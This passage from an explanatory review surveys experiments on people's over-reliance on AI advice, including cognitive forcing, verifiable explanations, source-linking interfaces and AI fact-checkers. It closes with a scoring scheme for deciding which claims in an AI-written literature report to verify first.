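Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Bad advice lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of them. Forcing did not meaningfully improve overall accuracy. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% when they saw the advice immediately, so forcing seems to have made them follow good advice a little less too.

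Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others from the forcing designs on the full task of choosing both ingredients. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no evidence that deciding first works better than waiting half a minute.

Evidence from work with language models is less clear. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o wrote for tasks such as summarising a news article. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third had to do both, and a control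 group did neither.

The group that looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than the group that considered changes, but did not do significantly better than the control group, which is the comparison that matters when deciding whether to add the exercise. Doing both exercises was no better than looking for assumptions alone.

The paper's regression also conflicts with its raw results. In the regression, looking for assumptions more than halves the odds of accurate feedback compared with the control group. But the regression also shows more accurate feedback on the drafts with errors than on the sound ones, while the raw results show the opposite. The most likely explanation is that the outcome is coded backwards in the regression. If so, the regression supports the exercise, but the experiment is hard to rely on until the team resolves the conflict.

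Forcing can also fail when the stakes are high. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

### Explanations that make an answer checkable

Making people pause does little good if they have no practical way to tell whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. Most explanations of AI advice describe how the system reached it, for example by highlighting the words that influenced it most. Such an explanation can look reasonable even when the answer is wrong.

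Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to confirm it. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. It doesn't matter whether the line reflects how the AI found the exit. By the same logic, a quotation that lets a reader confirm the dose in a trial is useful even if the model got the number from somewhere else.

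Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and ask whether people given AI explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the other 24, people working with the AI either failed to outperform both or did just as well without the explanations. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the results were already published, so the list is more an illustration of their theory than a test of it.

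An experiment that varies how much effort checking takes is a fairer test. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five such experiments with 731 people. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

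In the first experiment, showing the route reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). In the 10-by-10 and 25-by-25 mazes it made no clear difference, presumably because following the route saved little effort compared with solving the maze. In later experiments, over-reliance fell further when the route was easier to follow, and it also fell when a correct answer earned more money. People seem to check when checking takes little effort and the answer matters to them.

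These results support Fok and Weld, but a line through a wall is an unusually visible error. If a report quotes a real sentence about the wrong trial, nothing in the quotation will look odd. The results also suggest that links to passages should help most when the source is long, such as a 30-page trial report that would otherwise take a long time to search. Linking to a passage in a four-sentence abstract saves almost no time.

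Some claims cannot be verified from a single passage. Fok and Weld describe a harder maze problem in which the AI must say which of three exits is closest. Drawing the route to one exit is not enough, because the person needs to compare it with the routes to the other two. Similarly, a quotation from one positive trial cannot verify that the supplement reduces anxiety. The tool would have to show the results of all the trials side by side, including the negative one.

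### Interfaces that lower the cost of checking

In *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight researchers about how they use language models in literature reviews. Participants checked after every stage: whether the papers fitted the topic, whether the summaries were faithful, and whether a redraft had changed the meaning. They often checked by hand in a different program, for example by pasting a title into Google Scholar. Nothing recorded what they had already verified. Rewriting also created errors, because citations could move from one idea to another.

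The team derives six design goals from the interviews. Future tools should:

- organise papers according to how each discipline structures its knowledge;
- compare methods and results in a compact form and filter papers by relevance;
- link each statement to its original passage and track later revisions;
- preserve the author's own style;
- guide users in asking questions and explain the outputs;
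- use a language model as a judge of facts and citations at every step.

Eight interviews can reveal problems but can't show how common they are, and the team had not yet built its proposed system. The third goal has the best support from other research, since it directly reduces the time a check takes. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

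Their own study tested PaperTrail, a more detailed interface that splits an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims, matches them, and shows which claims in the answer lack support and which findings the answer left out. Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA used it to edit a 300-word AI draft about four papers on Mars exploration. They also did a similar task with a simpler interface, in which clicking a citation opened the source passage.

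With PaperTrail, average trust in the language model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but participants kept about as much of the AI's text as they did with the simpler interface. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the similarity between the draft and the final version was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the other. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use, and the paper suggests that learning a crowded interface in about 20 minutes left them little energy for editing.

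The similarity score measures how much participants changed the text, which doesn't show how well they checked it. A participant could correct an error by changing one number, or rewrite every sentence without opening a paper. The team did not count the errors that participants fixed. The simpler interface already linked to passages, so the study suggests that adding more information may not change what people do, but it gives no reason to drop the links.

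The same question applies to maps of evidence. *SciForge* (2026) shows a map from a drug-target search with 32 entries and four explicit claims. The map exposed a fabricated reference to a protein database that would otherwise have stayed hidden in a long transcript. This is one example from the tool's developers, so it does not show how often a busy user would spot such a reference.

Another way to direct attention is to run the same question several times and highlight where the reports differ, although this cannot reveal errors that all the runs share. The evidence on showing people alternative answers is indirect and mixed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people a model's top two answers to questions it had low confidence on. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but by a non-significant 5 points on those it got wrong.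 Differences between runs are therefore a good reason to open the source paper, but comparing runs is a poor substitute for reading it.

### The dispute over friction

Designers disagree about whether to slow researchers down. Those in favour point out that people accept fluent text too readily and that an optional check is easy to skip under a deadline. Buçinca and colleagues' results give them some support, since cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct decisions when the AI was wrong.

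The argument against friction is that it demands effort whether the output is right or wrong. A 30-second wait before each of the 40 claims in the supplement report would take 20 minutes, long enough to check four claims properly at five minutes each. Fok and Weld add that people are sensible to defer to a system much more accurate than they are, even if it later turns out to have been wrong. Making them reconsider might only introduce mistakes.

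One view is that software should do most of the checking. Rasheed and colleagues say the main burden on a careful reader is tracing claims back to passages, and they want tools to validate claims continuously while they write. Nogueira and colleagues similarly aim for a language model that judges every step. But an automatic checker also makes mistakes, and people may accept its results as carelessly as they accepted the original text.

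In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker and ran it on 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. The checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowd workers without help. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the crowd workers was right 71.3% of the time.

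In a second round, the team split crowd workers from the same pool into groups and showed each group different parts of the checker's output on these difficult sentences. The table compares three of the groups.

| What people saw | Correct when the checker was right | Correct when the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
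| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

People over-rely on a checker when it gives a verdict with its reasoning. Showing quoted evidence alone helped people when the checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Showing arguments for opposite verdicts also avoided over-reliance, but it did not help when the checker was right, perhaps because people ignored both arguments.

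Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the checker judged the sentences where its confidence was high and people with quoted evidence judged the other 280 by majority vote. Those 280 were only 15% of the sentences, and this split produced about 29% fewer errors than the checker alone.

Part of that gain may come from practice, because the people shown evidence took part later than those who were not. In a later round, unaided crowd workers had improved to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the checker's full output, including its confidence, now made them less accurate. Researchers experienced in their field might respond like these practised workers, but the experiment did not involve checking scientific papers.

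The results favour using automatic checking to choose which sentences people review, and hiding the software's verdict while they review them. They do not support leaving the remaining sentences to the software, because by the team's figures, about 125 of the checker's 236 mistakes were on sentences it had rated with high confidence. Ranking sentences by confidence would not have sent those to a person.

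### Which of the 40 claims to check first

The researcher with the supplement report should start with the claims where a minute of checking prevents the most harm. A rough score for each claim is

chance of error × harm if wrong ÷ minutes to check.

The numbers below are illustrative, with harm on a scale from 0 to 100. In practice, the chance of error could be estimated from the tool's measured error rates, its confidence marks and any differences between runs.

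| Claim | Chance of error | Harm | Minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large trial used 300 mg a day | 20% | 50 | 2 | 5.0 |
| One trial reported liver injury | 20% | 80 | 5 | 3.2 |
| The supplement reduces anxiety | 40% | 100 | 40 | 1.0 |
| The herb is native to India | 10% | 1 | 2 | 0.05 |

The dose comes first because it is used to calculate the average across trials and a link to the passage makes it quick to check. If the tool gave only the title of a long paper and the check took ten minutes, the dose's score would fall from 5.0 to 1.0. The liver claim is less likely to affect the other claims, but a mistake in it could hurt a patient. The herb's origin can wait, even though it takes only two minutes to check.

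The main conclusion has a low score because it takes so long to check, but it still ranks far above the background facts, and it is what most readers will remember. It is also the best place to slow the researcher down. The tool could show her a table of all the trials, ask her to write down what she thinks they establish, and only then reveal its own conclusion. The evidence that deciding first helps is modest, but doing it once takes little effort compared with doing it 40 times.

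Suppose she has an hour and a half, less than half the time it would take to check all 40 claims at five minutes each. She could spend 16 minutes on eight doses and effect sizes, 15 on three safety claims and 40 on the main conclusion. That leaves time for nine more claims at two minutes each. Six of these should be claims on which the runs disagreed or an automatic checker reported low confidence. She should draw the other three at random from the claims that looked safe, because a checker can report high confidence and still be wrong. If any of those three turns out to be wrong, she has a reason to check the rest, though finding all three correct would prove very little.

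For each claim, the tool should show the researcher the cited passage and its surrounding text before any verdict from a checker. It should also mark each claim she verifies and save the wording she checked. If she later asks the AI to shorten the report, the tool can remove the mark from every claim whose text or citation has changed, so that she knows what to check again.
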